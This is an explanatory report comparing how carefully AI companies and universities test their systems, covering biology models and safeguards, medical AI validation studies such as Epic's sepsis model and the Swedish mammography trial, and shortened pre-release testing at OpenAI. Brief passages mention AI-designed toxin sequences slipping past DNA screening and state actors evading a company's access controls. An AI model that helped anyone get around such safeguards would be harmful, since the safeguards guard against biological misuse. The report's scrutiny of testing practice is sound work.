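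The Foundation Model Transparency Index does cover Amazon, and both Amazon and Google finished in the middle in 2025. But its indicators range from training data to how people use the model, so most of the points are unrelated to safety tests. Reuel and colleagues note that an earlier edition covered risk evaluations only broadly, with indicators such as whether a company had reported evaluating unintentional harm. The index's researchers, like the Future of Life Institute, score companies but not universities.

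### Counts of safety papers

Companies and universities both publish research papers, so the two can be compared without a panel of graders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including MIT and Stanford. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as work on safety and reliability.

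Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The universities still produced more safety papers, roughly 430 to 240, because they published more than twice as many papers overall.

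The 16% includes research that serves the companies' commercial interests as well as the public. Much of their safety research is on alignment, or getting models to behave as intended, and a model that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers is both safer and easier to sell. The universities put relatively more of their effort into ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues say gets less attention at companies than it once did.

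Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. The researchers conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that arise once people use a product.

That conclusion is stronger than a keyword search can support. A paper about a tool for summarising patients' notes matches if its abstract mentions hospitals or clinicians, even if the paper doesn't cover the tool's safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research. The 6% and 4% therefore mainly measure how often researchers write about medicine and finance.

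The difference between universities and companies varied by subject. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies eight, a much larger gap than their overall output would explain. On medicine, the companies published nine papers and the universities 57 or 53. The preprint's text and table disagree on the universities' number, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. As a share of all their papers, the companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities did.

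This pattern fits the incentives described earlier, because coding errors annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small and the keywords are crude, but companies and universities seem to neglect different things.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) later published the study in the journal IEEE Access. It covered the same number of papers and reached the same main conclusions. Amazon was not one of the companies studied.

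Ahmed and colleagues are more critical of industry. They argue that AI companies publish very little on responsible AI compared with their large role in AI research. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 16%, because responsible AI usually refers to ethical, social and legal questions, which overlap with the ethics and bias research that Strauss and colleagues found mainly at universities. Work on making a model follow instructions would count towards the 16% but might not count as responsible AI. A company can therefore look committed or negligent depending on which papers count as safety research. Strauss and colleagues also chose five of the most research-minded companies in the industry, which may explain some of the difference.

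### Why these numbers don't measure testing

A safety test shows up in an audit only if the developer ran it and published it. So the share of systems with a published test is the share that developers tested, multiplied by the share of tested systems for which they published the test. An outsider can see only the first of these three shares.

Suppose that companies test 80% of their systems and publish tests for 30% of those, while universities test 50% and publish tests for 80% of those. An auditor would find published tests for 24% of company systems and 40% of university systems. Universities would look far more careful even though they tested a much smaller share of their systems. I made these figures up, but it's plausible that universities publish a larger share of their tests, because academics build careers on publications and company lawyers worry about them.

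For tests of dangerous abilities, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Large companies have promised to publish these results, and some laws now require them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A university group that tried a few dangerous prompts on its model and found nothing might not think the result worth mentioning in a paper.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report less about bias than they used to, which could mean that they test for it less, publish less of what they find, or both. The interviewee who said that bias isn't a priority and that companies downplay it seems to have meant both.

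Scores for detail don't solve the problem. A developer that runs one weak benchmark and describes it well can get a 3, while one that spends three months red-teaming and publishes nothing gets a 0. Reuel and colleagues say they assessed whether developers reported evaluations, not the quality of those evaluations.

Paper counts measure testing even less directly, because they credit whoever wrote the paper rather than whoever built the system. If Stanford researchers find that ChatGPT gives worse advice to some groups of people, the paper counts towards the universities' total, although Stanford has released nothing. The paper shows that academics are doing valuable scrutiny of OpenAI's product, but not that they would test their own models before release. Similarly, a Google paper about a new safety method counts whether or not Google ever uses the method in Gemini.

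Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their pre-release tests. This was sensible for a study of research, but it means a company could double its testing and describe all of it in system cards without changing its count.

Published results set a minimum for how many agents developers have tested. In the 2025 edition of the agent index, developers of five of the 30 agents disclosed internal safety results, so developers tested at least 17% of the agents. The true figure could be as high as 100% if the other developers ran tests without disclosing the results.

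## Biology models: a field where universities build most of the systems

Reuel and colleagues had only eight university releases to compare with 155 from companies. Universities have released hundreds of AI models in biology, so a comparison there wouldn't depend on so few projects.

A biological AI model learns patterns from data such as protein structures or DNA sequences, much as a language model learns them from text. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into or what a mutation will do to a virus. Others propose new proteins, drug molecules or stretches of DNA. Scientists use these models to develop drugs, vaccines and gene therapies.

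Some of these abilities could also help someone cause harm. A model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity could help vaccine designers, but it could also help someone who wants the virus to escape. Harmful requests are also harder to refuse with these models than with a chatbot. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a protein model receives only a sequence or a set of coordinates, which doesn't show what the user intends.

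It isn't clear how much help today's models would be. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which summarises a report from the US National Academies, describes them as limited in their ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. But researchers have already used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, reports that 16 of the 285 designs they made in the laboratory worked. The new viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones and endanger only *E. coli*, according to Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

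### What Epoch AI found in 1,196 models

Epoch AI has built a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Epoch searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint server and found roughly 34,000 papers. It used a language model to discard papers that didn't introduce a relevant model, based first on titles and abstracts and then on full texts. Another language model extracted details such as the training data and any safeguards. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand and checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

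Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. An earlier survey found safeguards on 3% of 375 biology tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the share seems to have barely changed.

Epoch AI was fairly strict about what counted as a precaution. It gave developers no credit for writing that their model's benefits outweigh its risks. A risk assessment had to be a formal process, and tests for dangerous abilities were recorded separately.

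Most of the models with precautions turn out to be frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the database includes because they can also do biology. Epoch AI reports percentages, and these are the whole numbers that fit them:

| | Frontier language models (22) | All other models (1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |
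| Any safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

The two groups also use different safeguards. Of the frontier language models with safeguards, 95% filter requests or answers, and 62% restrict access. Only 6% of the other models with safeguards use that kind of filter. Of these models, 65% use techniques applied after training, such as teaching the model to refuse, and 35% remove dangerous material from the training data. Some of them are research assistants built on language models, such as Google's AI Co-Scientist, which can refuse a request, unlike a protein model.

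Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, is one of those with filtered training data. Its developers left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens, and reported a risk assessment and tests for dangerous abilities. The company EvolutionaryScale also filtered the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. It compared that version with an unfiltered one to see how the filtering had changed its abilities, which is more than most developers do to check a safeguard.

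Other scientists can undo this filtering once the weights are open, as happened with the original Evo. It is also unclear how much the filtering achieves. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model needs data on a particular virus to reproduce it or could do so from more general data.

### Are companies more careful here?

Epoch AI compared safeguards by type of model, not by type of developer, so its figures don't show whether companies are more cautious than universities. Companies built all the frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Universities built most of the biology models, 1.4% of which have safeguards, but that group also includes models from companies and non-profits.

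The two groups' systems also differ in risk, which is the confounding problem described earlier. A frontier language model can answer questions on almost any subject for hundreds of millions of people, while many biology models do one narrow task for a few specialists. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) give the example of a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. They put it in the lowest of their four risk levels and would let anyone download it, so its developers weren't being careless if they added no safeguards.

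The best attempt to sort biology models by risk comes from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They began with 1,131 tools and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They considered what someone could misuse each tool to do, how mature it was and how available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern; 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case; and 29 as needing no immediate action.

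If high-concern tools make up 13 in every 1,131 models in Epoch AI's database, the 1,174 other models would include about 13 of them. Seventeen of the 1,174 have safeguards, and those 17 could include every dangerous model or none of them. The true number of dangerous models is probably higher than 13, because RAND Europe and its partner assessed only 57 tools in depth. Still, we can't tell from the 1.4% figure how many models lack a safeguard they need.

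We also can't assume that a model is safe because it is small. Curtis and colleagues mention a model that trains on a typical laptop in minutes and is among the most effective at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Most of the models in Epoch AI's database are small by modern standards, but some of them may still be dangerous.

The index's figures on openness are more worrying than the 1.4%. Eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open, so anyone could download and alter them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the subject, reports that the index showed no link between a tool's capabilities and how open it was. If developers were matching access to danger, the riskiest tools should be harder to get than the rest. The missing link is fairly good evidence of too little caution in the field, because it takes into account how dangerous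 the tools are.

*AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the published index doesn't name the 57 tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell who built the eight open ones, so these aren't evidence about universities in particular. Universities probably built several of them, since they build most biology models, but companies publish open models too. Meta's ESM-2 is the most common starting point for other models in Epoch AI's database, with 58 built on it.

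Epoch AI's data provide a rough check on whether companies do better in biology. About 25 of the 72 notable models had safeguards. If all 22 frontier language models count as notable, then only about four of the other 50 (8%) had safeguards. Companies built a much larger share of the notable models than of the database as a whole, so this figure would probably be higher if they routinely added safeguards to their biology models. But most of the companies' notable models could be language models, in which case the other 50 would be weak evidence about companies.

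Curtis and colleagues looked for developers who had assessed or reduced the risks of their biology models and described four cases. The developers were two companies (Google DeepMind and EvolutionaryScale), the Arc Institute, and a group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The Wisconsin group calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect humans and other mammals, and had independent experts consider the model's impact before releasing it. Half of the cases came from companies, which is a high share in a field that universities dominate, but famous companies' precautions are also easier to find. None of the four developers had set a threshold in advance for what result would be too dangerous.

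### What the database can't show

Epoch AI has no information on the developer for 331 of the models, about 28%. This makes any split between companies and universities uncertain, particularly because only 17 models outside the frontier group have safeguards. Moving five of those between the two groups could change the answer. Epoch AI has removed the safeguard information from the public version of its database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it and could then attempt the comparison fairly easily.

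The database depends on papers, so it misses most of what drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to know what the models can do or how thoroughly, if at all, the companies test them.

Restricting access to a biology model and filtering its training data both count as safeguards. Restricting access can protect a company's profits as well as the public, as with GPT-3, whereas a developer that filters the data accepts that the model may become worse at something.

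The count may also miss some precautions, because staff checked the safeguards that the language model found, but for most biology models nobody checked whether it had overlooked any. Like the audits, the database misses any precaution that developers left out of their papers. Even if the true number of safeguards outside the frontier group were twice the count, the share would still be only 2.9%.

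A larger problem is that Epoch AI did not measure how well any safeguard works. A filter that stops nearly every dangerous request counts the same as one that a determined user can bypass in an afternoon. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions while still answering legitimate ones. Aharony finds much less published work that directly measures the dangerous abilities of biology models.

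University researchers have been among the strongest critics of their own field. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a group from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release new biology models without basic safety assessments. The group added that other parts of the life sciences wouldn't tolerate this.

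### The academic case for openness

Many academic developers would reply that publishing a model is part of doing science properly. Curtis and colleagues wrote on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, a group of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that develop or use protein-design software. They argue that open models make results easier to check and have led to several advances by researchers who took apart somebody else's model, which a website that only returns answers wouldn't have allowed.

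They also argue that a computer design can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. Companies that sell custom DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, so governments might improve safety more by strengthening those checks than by restricting models. This is a good reason to improve the checks but a weaker reason to rely on them, because Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past them. The researchers then helped to fix the weakness.

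Some academics distrust the safety reasons that companies give. Google DeepMind consulted outside experts about the risks of AlphaFold 3, its model of how biological molecules fit together, and initially withheld the weights. After scientists complained in an open letter, an employee announced that the company would release them within six months. Curtis and colleagues write that this change raised questions about the original justification for withholding them. Google DeepMind may have had commercial reasons, or it may have decided that the risk was lower than it first thought.

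In a survey of about 50 people in the Rosetta community, most doubted the safety justifications that developers had given for restricting protein-design tools. Respondents were widely split on whether such restrictions are ever justified. Asked how they had evaluated biosecurity in their own work, none described assessing an AI model for risk. This is weak evidence about developers, because respondents chose to take part and many may use models without building them.

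### What controlled access would cost

Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, agree that most biology models pose little risk. They sort models into four levels and would restrict only the upper three. To get the weights of a level-two model, a user would need something like an institutional email address. At level three, the developer would also verify the user's identity and links to the scientific community, and at level four it would check the user's specific project. The requirements would drop by one level if people used the model through an interface on the developer's computers, because the developer could then watch for misuse.

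Hosting a model this way can also help legitimate users, since they don't need powerful computers or the expertise to install the model themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential safeguard because it determines whether developers can enforce the others.

Cost is a serious obstacle for a university group, which would have to pay for computing and legal advice and have somebody check the users. If 500 people applied each year and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Curtis and colleagues warn that a group that can't run such a system might have to make its model unavailable to everyone. Journals also often require authors to publish their code and data. Strict checks could exclude legitimate researchers at poorer or less famous institutions.

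Controlled access also works less well for small models. Withholding the weights achieves little if the code and training data are public and retraining takes little compute. Data is shared for 46% of the models in Epoch AI's database. To control access to a model that can be trained on a laptop, the developer would have to restrict the data as well as the weights.

Anthropic's experience suggests that hosting a model helps a company stop misuse but isn't enough. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, which it could do because the models were running on its own systems. But Anthropic also wrote that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls".

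The two sides are closer on who should pay for controls. Carter and Butchello want research funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who control access, and Curtis and colleagues say academic groups should get outside support if controls are warranted. Without help with hosting, the cheap options for a university group that believes its model is dangerous are to publish it anyway or keep it to itself. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, funded both Carter and Butchello's framework and Epoch AI's database.

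## Medical AI: validation studies and clinical trials

Epoch AI could count the safeguards on biology models but could not measure how well those safeguards work. Medical models are easier to check, because hospital records usually show whether a patient had the disease the model predicted. Companies and universities both build these models, and outsiders have tested quite a few of them.

The main danger of medical AI is error, since hardly anyone would want to misuse a program that reads mammograms. The program could miss a cancer, or raise so many false alarms that doctors learn to ignore it. Caution therefore mostly means finding out whether a model is accurate and useful before anyone's treatment depends on it.

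### From first test to clinical trial

The weakest way to test a medical model is to run it on the same patients whose records trained it, because it may have memorised them. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) lists a model for predicting severe illness in children. Its developers built it from the records of 105 children, eight of them severely ill, and tested it on the same 105. It got a perfect score, which is almost no evidence that it would work on other children.

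In internal validation, developers hold back some patients' data during training and test the model on it. This shows whether the model has just memorised its training data, but the patients still come from the same hospital, with the same scanners and doctors. External validation uses patients from somewhere else. According to *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), this matters partly because models trained on images from several hospital systems often learn to recognise where an image came from instead of signs of disease.

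External validation shows whether a model's answers are accurate, but not what happens when doctors use them. A doctor might ignore a correct alert or trust a wrong one. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need a trial in real care, ideally one that randomly assigns patients to be treated with or without the model.

Most of these studies report sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Suppose a model gives seven patients a risk score. Three have the disease, with scores of 9, 6 and 3, and four do not, with scores of 7, 5, 2 and 1. If the hospital sets the alert at 6 or above, the model flags two of the three sick patients, so its sensitivity is 67%. It does not flag three of the four healthy patients, so its specificity is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise the sensitivity to 100% but reduce the specificity to 50%.

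AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 12 possible pairs of a sick patient and a healthy one. The sick patient who scored 9 outranks all four healthy patients, the one who scored 6 outranks three, and the one who scored 3 outranks two. That makes nine pairs out of 12, or an AUC of 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

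### The evidence behind radiology products

In 2020, European hospitals could buy at least 100 AI products for interpreting scans, from 54 companies. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that 64 of the 100 had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. Only 18 had evidence about more than the software's accuracy, such as whether it changed radiologists' diagnoses, patients' treatment or costs.

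Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) updated the review with 173 products on sale in March 2023.

| | 2020 review | 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers using data from more than one centre | 30% | 41% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

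The first two rows show a large improvement. Weak products leaving the market explain little of it. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with evidence rose from 39% in 2020, about the same as for the whole market, to 81% in 2023. The falls in independent and forward-looking papers are small enough to be due to chance.

A product without a paper may still have been tested extensively. European law requires companies to have clinical evidence before they sell a medical device, but it does not require them to publish it. Under the older rules in force in 2020, though, companies could certify low-risk products themselves and did not need an outside body to review their test results. At least 32 of the 100 products were in that class. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found similar products in different classes, so one company might need an external audit while its competitor did not.

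Vendors produced or funded about half the papers. Neither review compares the results of these papers with those of independent ones, so we can't tell how much the vendors' involvement skewed the results in their products' favor. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found independent peer-reviewed papers on seven of 21 products, and no evidence that any of them helped patients recover better.

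### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, the AUC was 0.63. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,971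 stays, only 843 of which (12%) involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The gap came mostly from what Epic chose to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore partly learning to predict what doctors had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that his team and Epic disagreed about the definition of sepsis.

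Counting tests can be a misleading way to measure caution. Epic's validation was more than ten times the size of Michigan's but much less useful to a doctor, because Epic was answering an easier question.

Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. It would, but the model would also miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it was already missing. A better defence is that Michigan's result was not typical. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so the wide range is a reason for each hospital to run its own test.

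Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the results supported the company's figures. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

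Even a model with a good AUC can produce many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the study developed it. With a sensitivity of 60%, the model would flag about 25 of them. With a specificity of 83%, it would also flag about 163 of the other 959, so only about 13% of its alerts would be correct. That is barely higher than the first version's 12%, though the new version caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.

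The results also leave out some of the sickest patients because, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The score needed to catch 60% of the remaining cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients than it expected.

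Epic deserves criticism for its first model's performance, but hospitals chose to install it, and some of them belong to universities. All four health systems, including Michigan's, used the first version to trigger alerts until the second replaced it. Michigan switched in November 2024, about three years after its own researchers published their criticism. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Patients can therefore be exposed to a fault for years even if the company releases a fix fairly quickly.

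### COVID-19 prediction models

Early in the pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict who would become severely ill. By April 2020, Wynants and colleagues had found 66 of them. They rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that the reported accuracy was probably too optimistic. They recommended none for use.

The final version of the review, completed in 2022, was only slightly more encouraging. Wynants and colleagues assessed 606 models or validations of models for predicting the course of the disease or who was at risk of it. They rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 (5%) at low risk. The most common faults were samples that were too small and poor measurement of how well the model worked. A few models, including QCovid and ISARIC4C, performed adequately in the better studies.

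Models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans were no better. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found that only 61 of 319 relevant papers described their methods well enough to assess in detail. None of the 61 models was of potential clinical use. Forty-seven had only internal validation. Thirteen papers reported external validation, but in one, the "external" data included the scans used to train the model.

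Several teams made the basic mistake of comparing scans of adults with COVID-19 to scans of children without it. A model can do very well on that task by learning to tell adults from children. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* points out that an external test may not catch this kind of shortcut, because the same shortcut may work in the new data too.

Neither review sorted the models by who built them. The models came from the research literature, so most of their developers probably worked at universities and hospitals, but some may have worked for companies. Roberts himself held posts at Cambridge and AstraZeneca.

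If most of the models were academic, then academics' models also scored lower in outside testing, much as Epic's did. Among the studies at low risk of bias, those that developed a model reported a C index (the same as AUC for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.77 to 0.93, while external validations reported 0.56 to 0.78. These ranges cover different models, so they don't show how far any one model's score fell. But both academic and company developers seem too optimistic about models they have tested themselves.

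Comparing these models directly with the radiology products would be unfair, because university groups often publish their prototypes, while companies can quietly drop bad ones. The reviews therefore include academic failures but few commercial ones. The pandemic was also an emergency, and people were trying to help, but external validation was rare before it too. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 6% of papers on medical deep-learning algorithms included it.

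A published prototype that no doctor uses does little harm. Wynants and colleagues found that about 42% of the 381 newly developed models came in a form clinicians could use, including 35 web calculators. They advised against routine use of most of them until someone had validated them externally, but nothing prevented doctors from using them anyway.

### Google's breast and eye screening

In 2020, Google researchers led by Scott McKinney reported in *Nature* that an AI system for breast screening outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations other than those it was trained on. But they did not release their code, because it depended heavily on Google's internal tools.

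Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody outside Google could reproduce the work. The system combined three neural networks, and for two of them Google's paper didn't give the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. The critics suggested that Google could release the code without its internal tools, or at least publish the system's predictions alongside the correct answers. They wrote that without such materials the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology".

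McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) replied that releasing medical images widely could harm patients, that a model's parameters might reveal information about the people whose scans trained it, and that unrestricted access could put patients, doctors and developers at risk because liability for medical AI was unresolved. Privacy is a good reason to withhold scans and perhaps parameters, but a poor reason to withhold code, which contains no patient data. Withholding the model because of liability is a kind of caution, since it would keep hospitals from using a model that no regulator had approved, but it also protects Google.

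University researchers are not much better at sharing code. Only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed included any. Wu and colleagues compared about 2,600 papers on AI in health care from 2018 to 2024 by their authors' affiliations, and found that industry shared code slightly less often than academia but used public datasets more. They think the difference in dataset use is partly because they counted research hospitals, which have their own private patient records, as academic.

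The difference in code sharing is too small to matter much. Wu and colleagues searched the papers for words such as "GitHub". When they checked 30 papers by hand, they found that the search had been wrong about code in 13% of them and about datasets in 23%. They also compared papers by affiliation rather than funding, so a company-funded university paper could count as academic. Like the counts of papers on medical risks described earlier, these figures are weak evidence of how carefully anyone tested a model.

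Researchers who want to find out whether a model works on new patients need access to the model and to patient records more than they need its code. The Michigan researchers didn't need Epic's code, because their hospital already ran the model and had the patients' records. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had neither Google's system nor its data, so they could criticise Google's paper but not test its claim.

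Google's researchers also studied an eye-screening tool in 11 clinics in Thailand, and published the results in 2020. The tool examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and in earlier tests it was about as accurate as specialists. In the clinics, nurses often had to take the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected about a fifth of them as too poor to assess. Patients whose photographs it rejected might have to travel to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

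The tool was designed to reject blurred photographs because that is safer than guessing. It still failed some of the patients it was meant to help, and a test using only clear photographs would not have shown this. Google deserves credit for looking for such problems and publishing them, because the results did not make the product look good.

Google's breast-screening system took longer to reach clinics. In March 2026, a team from Google Research and several British hospitals and universities published *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which covers past scans and a prospective feasibility study. It came six years after the famous paper on the system, a long gap that may reflect Google's caution or just slow progress.

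### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for any of these systems comes from Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that screening missed, so a rise would suggest that using fewer readers was dangerous. The researchers specified in their protocol that the AI group's rate should not plausibly be more than 20% higher than the other group's.

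Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it just met the limit. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8% without AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

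ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, made the software, Transpara. Most of the researchers who ran the trial were at Lund University. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial, and ScreenPoint isn't among the listed funders.

The company's own account of the result shows why this separation is useful. ScreenPoint Medical announced in *MASAI RCT* (2026) that its software had "contributed to a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. The trial can't support that claim, because the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a real fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as the trial had. The trial did show that AI support was not much worse on interval cancers and found more cancers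 at screening, which is still very good news for the company.

A trial like this would be just as informative if a university had built the software. In medicine, who tests a model seems to matter more than who builds it. Outside researchers rated Epic's first model worse than Epic had, rated its second about the same, and found most COVID-19 models unfit for use. These are only a few cases, and researchers tend to investigate models that are famous or suspect. But in each case, people learned much more from the outside test than they could have from knowing whether a company built the model.

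European rules require evidence from a company that sells a diagnostic product but not from a researcher who only describes a model in a paper, so in this respect companies face the stricter standard. But the evidence can stay private, which has made regulation a weaker check than it could be. A hospital can't tell from a product's certificate whether anyone has run a trial like the Swedish one. In 2023, 69% of the certified radiology products had no published evidence beyond accuracy.

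Hospitals can do some of this testing themselves by running a new model for a few months with its alerts switched off and comparing its scores with what happened to their own patients. The four American health systems did this with Epic's old model after they had replaced it, but it would have been more useful before they first turned the alerts on.

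## Testing time and opinion: what testers, staff and surveys report

The Michigan researchers could study Epic's sepsis model for as long as they liked because their own hospital was already using it. Outside testers of an unreleased frontier model have only as much time as the company gives them. Several of these testers, as well as people inside OpenAI, have complained that this is too little.

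### Days instead of six months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers just days to examine its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a summary of the report, quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers at the company also said it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

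OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of "near final" models. In City AM's paraphrase, OpenAI doesn't deny that testers had less time. Testing a near-final model lets testers start earlier, but users then get a version that nobody has tested in full.

The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Anonymous insiders are often the only people who know how a company tested a model and will talk about it, and eight is a fairly large number. But people happy with the testing have little reason to call a journalist, and readers can't tell what the eight had seen or what they wanted.

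The comparison may also exaggerate the change. Windows Central writes that testers had "up to six months" with GPT-4, which is a maximum, while "just days" sounds closer to a minimum.

METR made a milder version of the complaint under its own name. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around the models, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work, so it had a reason to understate the problem.

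### Dated testing windows

System cards and testers' reports sometimes include dates, which are better evidence than anyone's impression of being rushed. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published ones. An AI model compiled the list and its author spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. These are most of them:

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
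|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before; access time not stated |
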